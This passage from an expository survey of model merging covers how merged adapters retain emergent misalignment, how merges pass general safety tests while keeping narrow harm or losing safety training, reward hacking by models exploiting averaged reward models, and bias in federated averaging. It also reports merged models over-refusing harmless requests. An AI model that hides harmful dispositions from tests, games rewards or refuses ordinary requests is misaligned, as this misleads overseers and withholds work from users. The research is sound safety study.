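ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_adapter + λΔW_other

Here ΔW is the change that an adapter makes to the base weights. Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner, module by module, to the same size as the first adapter, so that a given λ meant the same degree of dilution with any partner. They then calculated how much of each behaviour was left:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (original score − base score)

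The base models scored zero on both kinds of harm, so in these experiments retention is the merged rate divided by the original rate.

With a harmless partner, broad misalignment fell quickly. It hardly fell when the partner was the other harmful adapter for the same base model:

| Share of the partner (λ) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
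| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, harmful partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Over the whole range tested, merges of two harmful adapters kept between 83% and 96% of the weighted average of their parents' misalignment rates. For example, if one parent gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and the other 20%, an equal merge with 95% retention would give them 28.5% of the time. The rows for the benign partner instead use the undiluted harmful adapter's rate as the baseline. This matters little at λ = 0.5, where a weighted-average baseline would only raise retention from 1% to 2%.

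The formula suggests why the partner matters so much. Suppose each harmful adapter pushes the model one unit along a common direction that leads to broad misalignment. An equal merge of two harmful adapters adds half a unit from each, so the total push is still one unit. A benign partner adds nothing, which leaves half a unit. Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier work that found such a common direction in the activations of misaligned models. But the half-unit push left only 1% of the behaviour, so the rate of misaligned answers does not fall in proportion to the change in the weights.

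### Why a safety test can miss the remaining harm

When Zhou and Rodolà diluted the medical adapter for Qwen with the benign partner, broad misalignment disappeared faster than harmful medical behaviour. At λ = 0.4, the model retained 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its harmful medical behaviour. The gap had grown from 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1 to 27.

Suppose that the original adapter gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, and that merging reduced these rates to 3% and about 22%. A tester who sampled 50 answers to general questions from the merged model would have roughly a one in five chance of seeing no misaligned answers. General questions can reveal the original adapter's medical harm because the two kinds of harm occur together. Merging weakens that link, so a clean result on general questions no longer shows that the medical harm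 is gone. A tester who knows an adapter's subject can ask about it directly, but people who download a merged model may not know what went into it.

The pattern held in most comparisons. Zhou and Rodolà compared retention of the two kinds of harm at seven mixing weights for each of the four adapters. Retention was significantly higher for the narrow harm in 22 of the 28 comparisons and for the broad harm in none. Adding two more partners for the Llama adapters, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, brought the total to 44 of 56, and the broad harm still never had significantly higher retention. The size of the gap varied. With a random adapter as the partner, the medical adapter for Qwen kept 38% of its broad harm and 67% of its narrow harm, while the financial one kept 87% and 88%.

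The misleading range also has an upper limit. At λ = 0.5 with the benign adapter, both kinds of harm almost disappeared under every merging rule tested. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the retrieval adapter without rescaling it, a share of only 10% removed both kinds. A strong aligned adapter can therefore remove the harm completely, but a weaker one may remove only the part that a general test detects.

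To find out why the two harms fade at different rates, Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of each adapter without merging it. Keeping the largest 25% of the entries preserved 74% of the broad harm and 86% of the narrow harm on Qwen. Keeping a random 25% preserved neither. In all 30 trials with random subsets of different sizes, more of the narrow harm survived. With 60% of the entries left, about 30% of the narrow harm remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad harm never exceeded about 10%. They conclude that an adapter stores the behaviour it was trained for redundantly, so that losing some entries matters less, and stores the broad misalignment with little redundancy.

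Their comparison of merging rules complicates the case for TIES. With a benign share of 10% on Qwen, simple interpolation preserved 85% of both kinds of harm, while TIES removed more of the broad harm than the narrow, preserving 48% and 66% respectively. DARE preserved about as much as interpolation. The random deletions just described did much more damage than DARE, probably because DARE enlarges the entries it keeps. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to protect the tasks each parent had trained for, but here it weakened even those. That might help an engineer remove a bad disposition, but TIES would probably weaken a useful skill too.

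Two checks give the judge model's measurements some support. A second judge model, from another developer, agreed well with the first on 621 answers (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one human agreed with the first on 90% of 62 answers. The medical results are somewhat firmer than the financial ones because Zhou and Rodolà had to write the financial questions themselves.

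### An ability that merging could not produce

Zhou and Rodolà also studied activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent oracle had learned to classify this activity, and the other to answer questions about system prompts. A joint oracle had trained on both tasks. The researchers tested an ability that was strong in the joint oracle but weak in both parents.

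The oracles had to extract a secret word that a target model's developers had trained it to conceal, a task none of the oracles had trained for. The parents found the word in at most 9.5% of cases, their merges in 6.2% to 12.6%, and the joint oracle in 23.7%. The best merge thus had 53% of the joint oracle's success rate on this task, compared with 84% of its accuracy on classification, which was one of the trained tasks.

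Interpolation and task arithmetic only scale the parents' weight changes and add them up, so the merged model's change always lies in the span of the parents' changes. Suppose one parent's change is (1, 0, 0), the other's is (0, 1, 0) and the joint model's is (1, 1, 2). Scaling the parents' changes by α and β and adding them gives (α, β, 0), which can match the first two numbers of the joint model's change but never the third. The part it can match has a squared length of 1² + 1² = 2, which is 33% of the joint model's total of 6.

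For the real oracles, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the α and β that minimised

‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_classification − βΔW_questions‖²

The best combination of the two parents' changes captured 37% of the joint oracle's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing the combination separately for each module raised these shares only to 40% and 33%, so most of what the joint oracle had learned was absent from both parents. The parents' changes were almost perpendicular, so they barely cancelled each other.

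Weight changes outside the span might not affect behaviour, so Zhou and Rodolà also tested the missing part directly. The base model found no secret words when they added only the missing part to it. The merge with the best-fitting α and β found the word in 9.7% of cases on Qwen3-8B. As they gradually added the missing part to that merge, accuracy rose almost linearly to the joint oracle's 23.7%. The missing part is therefore needed, but it works only in combination with what the parents supply. TIES can leave the span because it sets individual entries to zero, but it did no better than the other merges.

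If this result applies more widely, engineers cannot rely on merging to recreate an ability that arises only when a model learns two things together. Merging might also fail to recreate a harmful disposition that needs joint training, though Zhou and Rodolà did not test one. All their experiments used low-rank adapters. The three patterns may not hold for merges of complete models, which also average parts that these adapters leave untouched, such as the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word or word fragment) and the output layer.

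### Mixing an aligned model with its base

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged complete models by interpolating between base models and the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. They wanted to improve calibration, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2 percentage points for the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B and 53 points for the instruction-tuned version.

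Interpolation recovered much of that calibration and sometimes also improved accuracy. A merge with 40% weight on the instruction-tuned model scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. The calibration gap shrank to 22 points. These merges used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, but straight-line merges gave similar results. Going past the instruction-tuned model did not help, and doubling the length of the task vector cut the IFEval score to 10.3%.

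The safety results were very different. Hu and colleagues measured safety with ToxiGen, a benchmark based on implicit hate speech, where higher scores mean safer models. Gemma scored 43.2 before alignment and 86.4 after it. A merge with 90% of the aligned version scored 58.2, and an equal merge scored 43.3, almost the same as the base. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.3 before alignment, 82.8 after it, and 58.1 in the 90% merge.

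These scores show an uneven loss when measured as retention, with the base model as zero. At a share of 90%, Gemma kept about 98% of its gain from alignment training on IFEval and on hard mathematics problems, but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen. Qwen kept none of its ToxiGen gain. An engineer who picked the merge by its skill scores would see almost no loss.

Merging barely changed scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which lower scores are safer. Gemma's scores stayed between 56 and 59 across the whole range, and Qwen's between 58 and 63. The aligned versions had nearly as much hazardous knowledge as the base models, so merging them could not remove or restore much of it. Merging could change how the models treat toxic language, because the two versions differed in that respect.

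Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk, because the base model is already public and no merge is less safe than the base. Their scores do not fully support the second claim. Most of the Qwen merges scored one or two points below the base on ToxiGen and slightly above both parents on WMDP, though these differences are small and may be noise. A bigger problem is that the argument compares the merge only with the base model. A developer who likes the improved calibration will probably use the merge in place of the aligned model, and the merge is much less safe than that model on ToxiGen. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before anyone deploys such a merge.

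### Refusal without recognition

A merge can also keep one safety behaviour and lose another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, changing all the parameters. One copy learned from CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade how harmful a request is on a scale of four levels. The other learned from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, to refuse harmful requests. They merged the two in equal shares by four methods:

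| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Spherical merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merged model refused most attacks but graded harm less accurately than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The models probably refused many of the prompts they should have graded. They also refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests. They would appear safe on a test that counted only refused attacks, although they had lost the ability to tell a serious danger from a minor one.

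Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the relative size of the two task vectors. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer, perhaps because the refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on 9,000. When the two vectors had opposite signs for a parameter, the refusal vector's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time. TIES favours large changes at each step, which is consistent with the finding that its merged model lost almost all of its grading ability.

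To test the size explanation, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Refusal weakened, but grading did not recover under three of the four methods. Its accuracy was 10.5% in the linear and spherical merges and 0.4% with TIES. Only DARE-TIES changed the balance between the two skills, with 20.0% of harm graded correctly and 29.2% of attacks refused. The researchers regard these results as support for the size explanation, but the support is partial because the new refusal model was also weaker at refusing before merging, and size alone does not explain why grading stayed so poor.

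The ability to grade levels of harm may simply be easier to break than the ability to refuse. Choudhary and colleagues found that the grading model depended on 76 of its 104 attention heads and the refusal model on 63. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that grading had needed, yet they could not grade. A model can refuse by giving one kind of response to many prompts, whereas grading requires fine distinctions between similar prompts, which averaging may blur. The study tested only one small model and one pair of tasks, so it cannot establish whether this explanation is correct.

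### Why the results differ

Choudhary and colleagues also cite *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, a 2024 paper by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, which showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. In Zhou and Rodolà's work, merging with a benign model instead removed most of the misalignment. The two findings are compatible because the outcome in each case depends on what the other models contribute and how strongly.

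The retention formula makes it possible to compare the more recent studies. For each behaviour, the table counts the score before fine-tuning as 0% and the fine-tuned model's score as 100%:

| Behaviour and partner | Partner's share | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, benign adapter | 10% | 78% |
| The same merge | 50% | 1% |
| ToxiGen safety in Gemma-3-12B, its base model | 10% | 35% |
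| The same merge | 50% | 0% |
| Refusal of attacks in Gemma-3-1B, grading model | 50% | 88% |
| The same, after training on 9,000 examples | 50% | 62% |

By Zhou and Rodolà's account, refusal should have faded quickly, because the grading model refused almost no attacks. One likely reason it didn't is the size of the updates. Zhou and Rodolà made the two adapters equally large, while Choudhary and colleagues left the refusal vector several times larger than the vector it was merged with. People who merge downloaded models usually don't adjust the sizes, so a harmful model with a large task vector could outweigh several aligned ones, as the subtitle of Hammoud and colleagues' paper suggests. A large aligned vector could also outweigh a harmful one, as the retrieval adapter did.

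The behaviours also differ in whether they were trained directly. Refusal was trained on the WildJailbreak data, and Choudhary and colleagues tested it on the same kind of prompt. Broad misalignment was a side effect of training on a narrow harm, and the narrow harm lasted longer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the narrow harm also disappeared when the models were merged in equal shares, and grading collapsed even though it was a trained skill.

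The merge partners were also different kinds of model. Hu and colleagues mixed in 10% of the base model, whose task vector relative to itself is zero, so they roughly scaled all the changes from alignment training down to 90%. A benign adapter also adds its own changes, which may push the model towards ordinary helpful answers or may be unrelated to safety.

The tests measure different things, too. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, WildJailbreak counts refusals, and Zhou and Rodolà's judge rated free answers to eight questions. A merged model could do well on one of these and badly on another, so saying that merging preserves or destroys safety means little without naming the behaviour. The models also ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and some researchers merged adapters while others merged complete models. Choudhary and colleagues propose repeating their original merge with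 the two task vectors scaled to equal length. If refusal still survived and grading still collapsed, the size of the updates could not be the main cause.

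## Averaging agents that want different things

The merges described so far mostly combined models with different skills or different safety training. Two agents may also have different goals, and an engineer who wants a compromise can average their actions, their reward functions or their parameters. These three methods can produce quite different behavior from the same two agents.

### Averaging actions

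Suppose two drivers meet an obstacle in the middle of the road. One steers 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. Either would pass safely, but the average of −30 and +30 is 0, so a car that follows the average drives into the obstacle. Averaging fails here even though both drivers want to avoid a collision.

Averaging two good actions is safe when everything between them is also good. If one driver prefers 50 kilometres an hour and the other 60, then 55 is probably acceptable to both. When the middle is dangerous, the car can choose one driver at random, but it must follow that driver through the whole manoeuvre. If one driver would steer left and the other right, a car that chooses again every tenth of a second will travel roughly straight ahead, because it follows each driver about half the time.

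Averaging the drivers' reward functions avoids the collision. Suppose the first driver values passing on the left at 1, passing on the right at 0.8 and a collision at −10, and the second driver's values are the same but with left and right swapped. The averages are 0.9, 0.9 and −10, so passing on either side is equally good and a collision is the worst outcome.

### Averaging reward functions and the problem of scale

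Averaging rewards requires a common scale. Here agents A and B value three options, first as given and then with all of B's values multiplied by ten:

| Option | A | B | Average | B × 10 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.3 |

Z has the highest average at first and is a reasonable compromise. After the multiplication by ten, Y wins, which is B's favourite. Yet B's behaviour is the same as before, because it still prefers Y to Z and Z to X and would make the same choices between gambles. Any multiplier above 1.5 is enough to make Y the winner.

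We therefore can't tell from B's choices which set of numbers we should average with A's. An engineer could rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, which gives Z the highest average again in this example. But the result then depends on which options are included. If we add an option W that A values at 0 and B at −9, B's original values for X, Y and Z become 0.9, 1 and 0.96 after rescaling, while A's stay the same. Adding W gives X the highest average, at 0.95, even though neither agent would choose W.

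The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that is often cited in favour of adding up values. It assumes that each member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, and that the group does the same. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under these conditions the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

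U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

If the group must also prefer any gamble that some members prefer and none opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives, such as scoring each outcome by how well the worst-off member does, but it does not supply the weights. Both averages in the table satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. A and B each prefer Z for certain to a coin toss between X and Y, and both averages preserve that preference, but one ranks Z first and the other ranks Y first. Choosing between the averages requires a judgement about how much a gain for B matters compared with a gain for A.

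The theorem's assumptions can also be disputed. In the first average, X and Y both score 0.5, so the group is indifferent between giving A its favourite outright and tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer and that a group may reasonably prefer it. The theorem also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities, but agents with different training may not.

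Agreeing on how much weight each goal gets doesn't guarantee that training will produce a model that reflects those weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models that learned to write formal models of work processes. When correct syntax received 60% of the combined reward, a Llama model scored only 0.662 on syntax, compared with 0.926 under another reward function. The heavier weight seems to have made training unstable, and the model settled into a narrow range of mostly rule-breaking outputs. The same weighting partly worked on a Qwen model.

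### Rewarded soups

An engineer who averages rewards has to fix the weights before training and start another run whenever they change. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training on each reward separately and averaging the resulting agents:

1. Start from one base model that can already do the task, such as a language model that follows instructions.
2. Make one copy for each reward function, and train it by reinforcement learning on that reward alone.
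3. Interpolate the copies' parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ, with mixing weights that add up to 1.
4. Choose the mixing weights for a particular user. If the user has said how much each reward matters, use those shares. Otherwise, try several merges on sample inputs and keep the one that best suits the user.
5. Run that merge as a single model.

With two rewards, averaging takes two training runs. Each compromise between the rewards then requires only averaging the two trained agents and testing the result. Training directly on the mixed reward (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂ takes a separate run for every value of μ, so covering the range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would take eleven runs.

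Rame and colleagues explain the method's success partly by showing that averaging the parameters of two similar models approximates averaging their outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between the parameters. Suppose a model's output is θ². For θ = 1 and θ = 1.2, the average output is 1.22 and the averaged parameter gives 1.21, an error of 0.01. For θ = 1 and θ = 3, the average output is 5 and the averaged parameter gives 4, an error of 1. The distance is ten times as large in the second case, and the error is a hundred times as large.

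Where this approximation holds, if two copies of a driving network output steering angles of −30 and +30, the averaged network will output something close to 0, so it has the same fault as averaged actions. A language model outputs scores for many possible next words, so averaging the scores still leads to a real word. When Rame and colleagues merged a copy trained to write complete summaries with one trained to write factually faithful ones, the summaries lost details as the second copy's share grew, but the sentences stayed grammatical.

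Reward scale affects a merge differently from training on the average reward. Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ. A's reward is 1 − θ² and B's is 1 − (θ − 1)², so A's copy ends training at θ = 0 and B's at θ = 1. An equal merge gives 0.5, and so does training on the average of the two rewards. If B's reward is multiplied by ten, B's copy still ends at 1 and the equal merge is still 0.5, but training on the average reward ends at 10/11, or about 0.91.

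An equal merge is thus less sensitive to the units chosen for the rewards. However, equal mixing weights don't make the two rewards count equally. Rame and colleagues show for this kind of reward that the best mixing weights depend on the user's preferences and on how steeply each reward falls away from its peak. In practice, reinforcement learning also usually penalizes moving away from the starting model. Multiplying B's reward by ten would make it outweigh that penalty more easily, so B's copy would move further and have more influence on the merge.

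### How close the merges came to the best trade-offs

A trade-off is Pareto-optimal if no reward can be raised without lowering another. Nobody knows the true Pareto-optimal set for a large network, so Rame and colleagues used models trained directly on mixed rewards as their standard. They compared the two curves of trade-offs by the area between each curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better:

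| Task | Rewards | Merged models | Models trained on mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factuality | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factuality | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | 0.140 | 0.140 |

BLEU1 and ROUGE measure how much a caption's words overlap with those in captions written by people. The summaries came from LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, with adapters trained on each reward. Across these tasks, the merged models matched the more compute-intensive method or came within about 8% of it. They also scored higher on each reward than the weighted average of their parents' scores.

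Other tests gave broadly similar results. In one, two copies of a simulated humanoid learned to walk. One was rewarded only for speed, while the other was also penalized for large movements. The merges balanced risk and caution, but a humanoid trained with an intermediate penalty did slightly better. In image generation, a merge with 10% or 20% of a second copy beat the first copy even on the aesthetic reward the first was trained on. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging may also smooth out random variation between training runs.

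Merging did worse when the rewards conflicted more. In captioning, training on METEOR lowered the other scores, and training on mixed rewards beat merging when METEOR was one of the rewards. Results also got worse in image generation when the researchers added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that merging will probably do less well with fully opposed rewards, because training then pushes the copies further apart.

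Their mathematical bound supports this explanation in a simplified case. Suppose both rewards matter equally and each copy loses the same amount on the other's reward. Let M be the largest ratio between how sharply the two rewards penalise a change in the same parameter. If M is 1, a merge can be optimal. The best merge falls short of the best possible model by at most about 3% of the loss each copy has on the other's reward if M is 2, and about 17% if M is 10. The bound assumes quadratic rewards, which is realistic only if the copies stay close together.

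Rame and colleagues also found that adding a captioning model trained on an equal mix of rewards to the merge improved its trade-offs, so the original merges had missed some good compromises. Most of their rewards were related measures of quality. For example, the four reward models used for a conversational assistant all measured whether an answer was adequate. The experiments provide good evidence that engineers can balance several measures of good work by merging, but little evidence about agents whose aims truly conflict.

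### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers usually want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of combining them. They sorted ten datasets of preferred and rejected answers into five groups by the qualities annotators had judged. One method was to train a single model on a mixture of all the data, and the other was to train a separate copy on each group and merge the five copies. They tried three ways of mixing data and twelve ways of merging, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

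The aims did conflict. Training for honesty alone lowered the harmlessness score by 3.4% on Llama and 5.2% on Mistral. Training for harmlessness alone lowered honesty by 0.3% and 5.1%. Yang and colleagues summarised each combined model by its average percentage gain on the three aims over the starting model:

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Plain parameter average | +7.39% | +0.04% |
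| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TSVM | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

Simple averaging did not beat the best data mixture on either model, but TSVM did. TSVM splits each layer's task vector into its main directions, keeps the strongest, and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them. RESM, the researchers' own extension of TSVM, adjusts each model's contribution and the number of directions kept, layer by layer. These results favour merging only if the engineer uses a method that reduces interference. The comparison also included twelve merging methods but only three data mixtures, which gave merging more chances to produce the best result.

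The problem of scale also affects the overall figures. On Llama, RESM improved helpfulness by 1.4%, honesty by 8.8% and harmlessness by 34.7%, so harmlessness accounts for about three quarters of its total gain. The harmlessness score is the average of two tests, one of safety and one of whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests. RESM raised the refusal score from 27.0 to 69.3, but the safety score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. The best data mixture scored 92.1 on safety. A developer who cared most about safety would therefore prefer the data mixture on Llama, although RESM has the higher overall figure.

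On Mistral, RESM improved both harmlessness tests, and safety rose from 78.1 to 84.3, but honesty fell from 62.2 to 61.5. Averaging percentage gains counts a small loss of honesty as acceptable when there is a larger gain elsewhere, so the formula includes a value judgement.

### Averaging several judges of the same thing

The case for averaging is stronger when several models are trained to measure the same thing but make different mistakes. One example is reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score answers. Developers use these scores to train a language model. Reward hacking happens when the language model learns to give answers that score well but aren't good.

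In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce reward hacking by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pre-trained network and averaging their parameters. If one reward model has learned to overrate long answers and the others have not, averaging dilutes the mistake. The method worked on summarisation, but *WARM* acknowledges that averaging does not remove every bias in the preference data, as Roger Montti reported in Search Engine Journal.

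Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the mathematics for averaging judges' scores, which also applies to averaged parameters as far as these approximate averaged scores. They treat each score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

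σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)·ρ)

As J grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second approaches ρ. The panel is as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges:

| Correlation between errors | 4 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred judges is no more accurate than averaging two independent ones. Judges trained on related data, from one pre-trained network, can easily share errors. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared error, because the error appears in every score. Similarly, merges of two harmful adapters kept most of the broad misalignment that both adapters had.

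Disagreement between judges can't reveal such an error either. Suppose one answer deserves a 6 and another deserves a 5 but flatters the reader, and all three judges overrate flattery by 2 points. They might give the better answer 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5, and the flattering one 6.7, 7.0 and 7.3. The flattering answer wins by a point on average, and its scores are closer together. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot identify a shared error, because they would be the same if the flattering answer really deserved a 7.

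Searching for high scores makes the problem worse. If a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This assumes roughly bell-shaped errors and no constant offset for the prompt. With 100 answers, the limit is about 3.0σ for one judge, where σ is the standard deviation of a single judge's error. For ten judges, it is about 1.0σ if their errors are uncorrelated and 2.3σ if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

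The judges in this analysis all estimate one quality, so an engineer can put their scores on a common scale by testing them against outside evidence of that quality. Afrin and Shihab note that converting scores to ranks is not enough. Agents A and B have no such common target, because their goals differ and neither goal is a mistaken version of the other. Averaging their rewards shrinks whatever is peculiar to one agent, just as averaging scores shrinks one judge's error, but what is peculiar to an agent may be a legitimate preference held by a minority of users.

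### Later tests of averaged judges

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward averaged from four evaluators, which were the model itself and three others from different developers. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Evaluators from different families evidently still had weaknesses that the model could exploit at the same time.

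That experiment averaged scores, whereas WARM averages parameters. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM and other defences in *Alignment Tampering*, and found that WARM did not stop a bias that all the reward models had learned from their preference data.

Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a test that runs the code an agent has written. Afrin and Shihab show that a single stronger judge is a weaker check than it seems, because its random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. An engineer may therefore blame the panel for the judge's mistakes. They propose using two outside checks whose errors are independent of each other, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a judge that was never part of the panel. The engineer can then recover the panel's true pattern of error from the covariance between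 the errors measured against one check and those measured against the other.

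## Bias in models trained by repeated averaging

When engineers merge finished models, they average them once. Federated learning averages models repeatedly during training, and each round starts from the previous average. An agent with biased data therefore adds its bias in every round, while agents with unbiased data keep counteracting it through their own training.

### One round of federated averaging

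McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method for data that are too private or too large to collect in one place, such as what people type on their phones. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current shared parameters θ to the agents, usually called clients or parties.
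2. Each agent k trains its copy on its own nₖ examples and arrives at parameters θₖ.
3. Each agent returns θₖ, or the change θₖ − θ, but keeps its data.
4. The server averages the results in proportion to the amount of data, where N is the total number of examples and K the number of agents:

θ_new = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + n_Kθ_K) / N

Suppose three agents have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and training moves one shared parameter from 1.0 to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 respectively. Weighted by number of examples, the new shared value is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.05. An unweighted average would be 1.2.

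McMahan and colleagues' method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that averages after every step, because each agent takes many training steps between rounds.

Agents that run on language models usually exchange only adapters. For example, the server in *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages each of an adapter's two thin matrices separately. This isn't quite the same as averaging the changes that the adapters make. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one agent has 1 and 1 while another has 3 and 3. Their changes are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, which average 5, but averaging the matrices first gives 2 × 2 = 4.

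### How local models drift apart

Client drift is the gap between the direction an agent's own data push the model and the direction that would suit all the agents' data combined. *A Novel Pearson Correlation-Based Merging Algorithm for Robust Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) attributes it to differences between the agents' data, which pull each agent toward its own optimum.

The one-parameter agents A and B, whose rewards were highest at θ = 0 and θ = 1, show the effect. With B's reward multiplied by ten, the best compromise was about θ = 0.91. With equal amounts of data, the agents approach this value if they average after every small step. But if each trains to completion before reporting, A returns 0 and B returns 1 in every round, so the shared parameter stays at 0.5 however many rounds they run.

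*SCAFFOLD* (2019) corrects for drift by estimating the server's update direction c and each agent's direction cₖ, then adjusting the agent's local training by the difference c − cₖ. With this correction, training provably converges however much the agents' data differ. But it converges towards the model that best fits the combined data, so any bias those data support remains.

Drift can also hide knowledge without destroying it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) describes image classifiers trained by agents whose data had very different mixes of classes. After averaging, accuracy on some classes fell almost to zero. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity recognised images far better than the model did, and retraining only the last layer restored part of the accuracy. The experiments covered image classes,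 so they don't show whether an agent's bias can also remain inside a shared model that no longer displays it.

### A linear model of shared bias

Let s be the strength of some bias in the shared model. In each round, a share q of the agents pulls the bias towards b and the rest pull it towards 0. Training closes a fraction α of the distance, so the biased agents return (1 − α)s + αb and the others return (1 − α)s. If all the agents have equal amounts of data, the server's average is

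s′ = q[(1 − α)s + αb] + (1 − q)(1 − α)s = (1 − α)s + αqb

The shared bias stops changing when s′ = s, which happens at s = qb. With q = 0.1 and b = 1, it settles at 0.1. If it starts at zero and α = 0.2, it reaches 0.067 after five rounds, 0.089 after ten and 0.099 after twenty.

If the agents had trained separately, the biased tenth would have ended with a bias of 1 and the others with a bias of 0. Federation lowers the bias of each biased agent by 0.9 and raises that of each other agent by 0.1. The average bias is 0.1 either way, so in this model averaging redistributes bias without adding any.

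After the shared value has settled at 0.1, each round of local training still raises it to 0.28 in a biased agent and lowers it to 0.08 in an unbiased one, and the server's average returns both to 0.1. The bias persists as long as the biased agents stay, but if they leave, the remaining agents reduce it by a fifth in each round, to about 0.01 after ten rounds.

This outcome depends on the two groups pulling equally hard. Suppose the biased agents close a fraction β of the distance and the others a fraction α. The bias then settles at

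s = qβb / (qβ + (1 − q)α)

If β is twice α and a tenth of the agents are biased, the shared bias reaches 0.18 instead of 0.1. If the other agents' data are unrelated to the trait, α = 0 and their training doesn't reduce the bias, so the shared model eventually moves all the way to b. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, it covers 87% of that distance in 100 rounds.

If the server weights each agent by its number of examples, q is the biased agents' share of the data, so one agent with a lot of data can affect the average more than many agents with little. The model assumes averaging throughout. A population that copied its best agent would instead take on whatever bias that agent had.

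### Federated training on US census data

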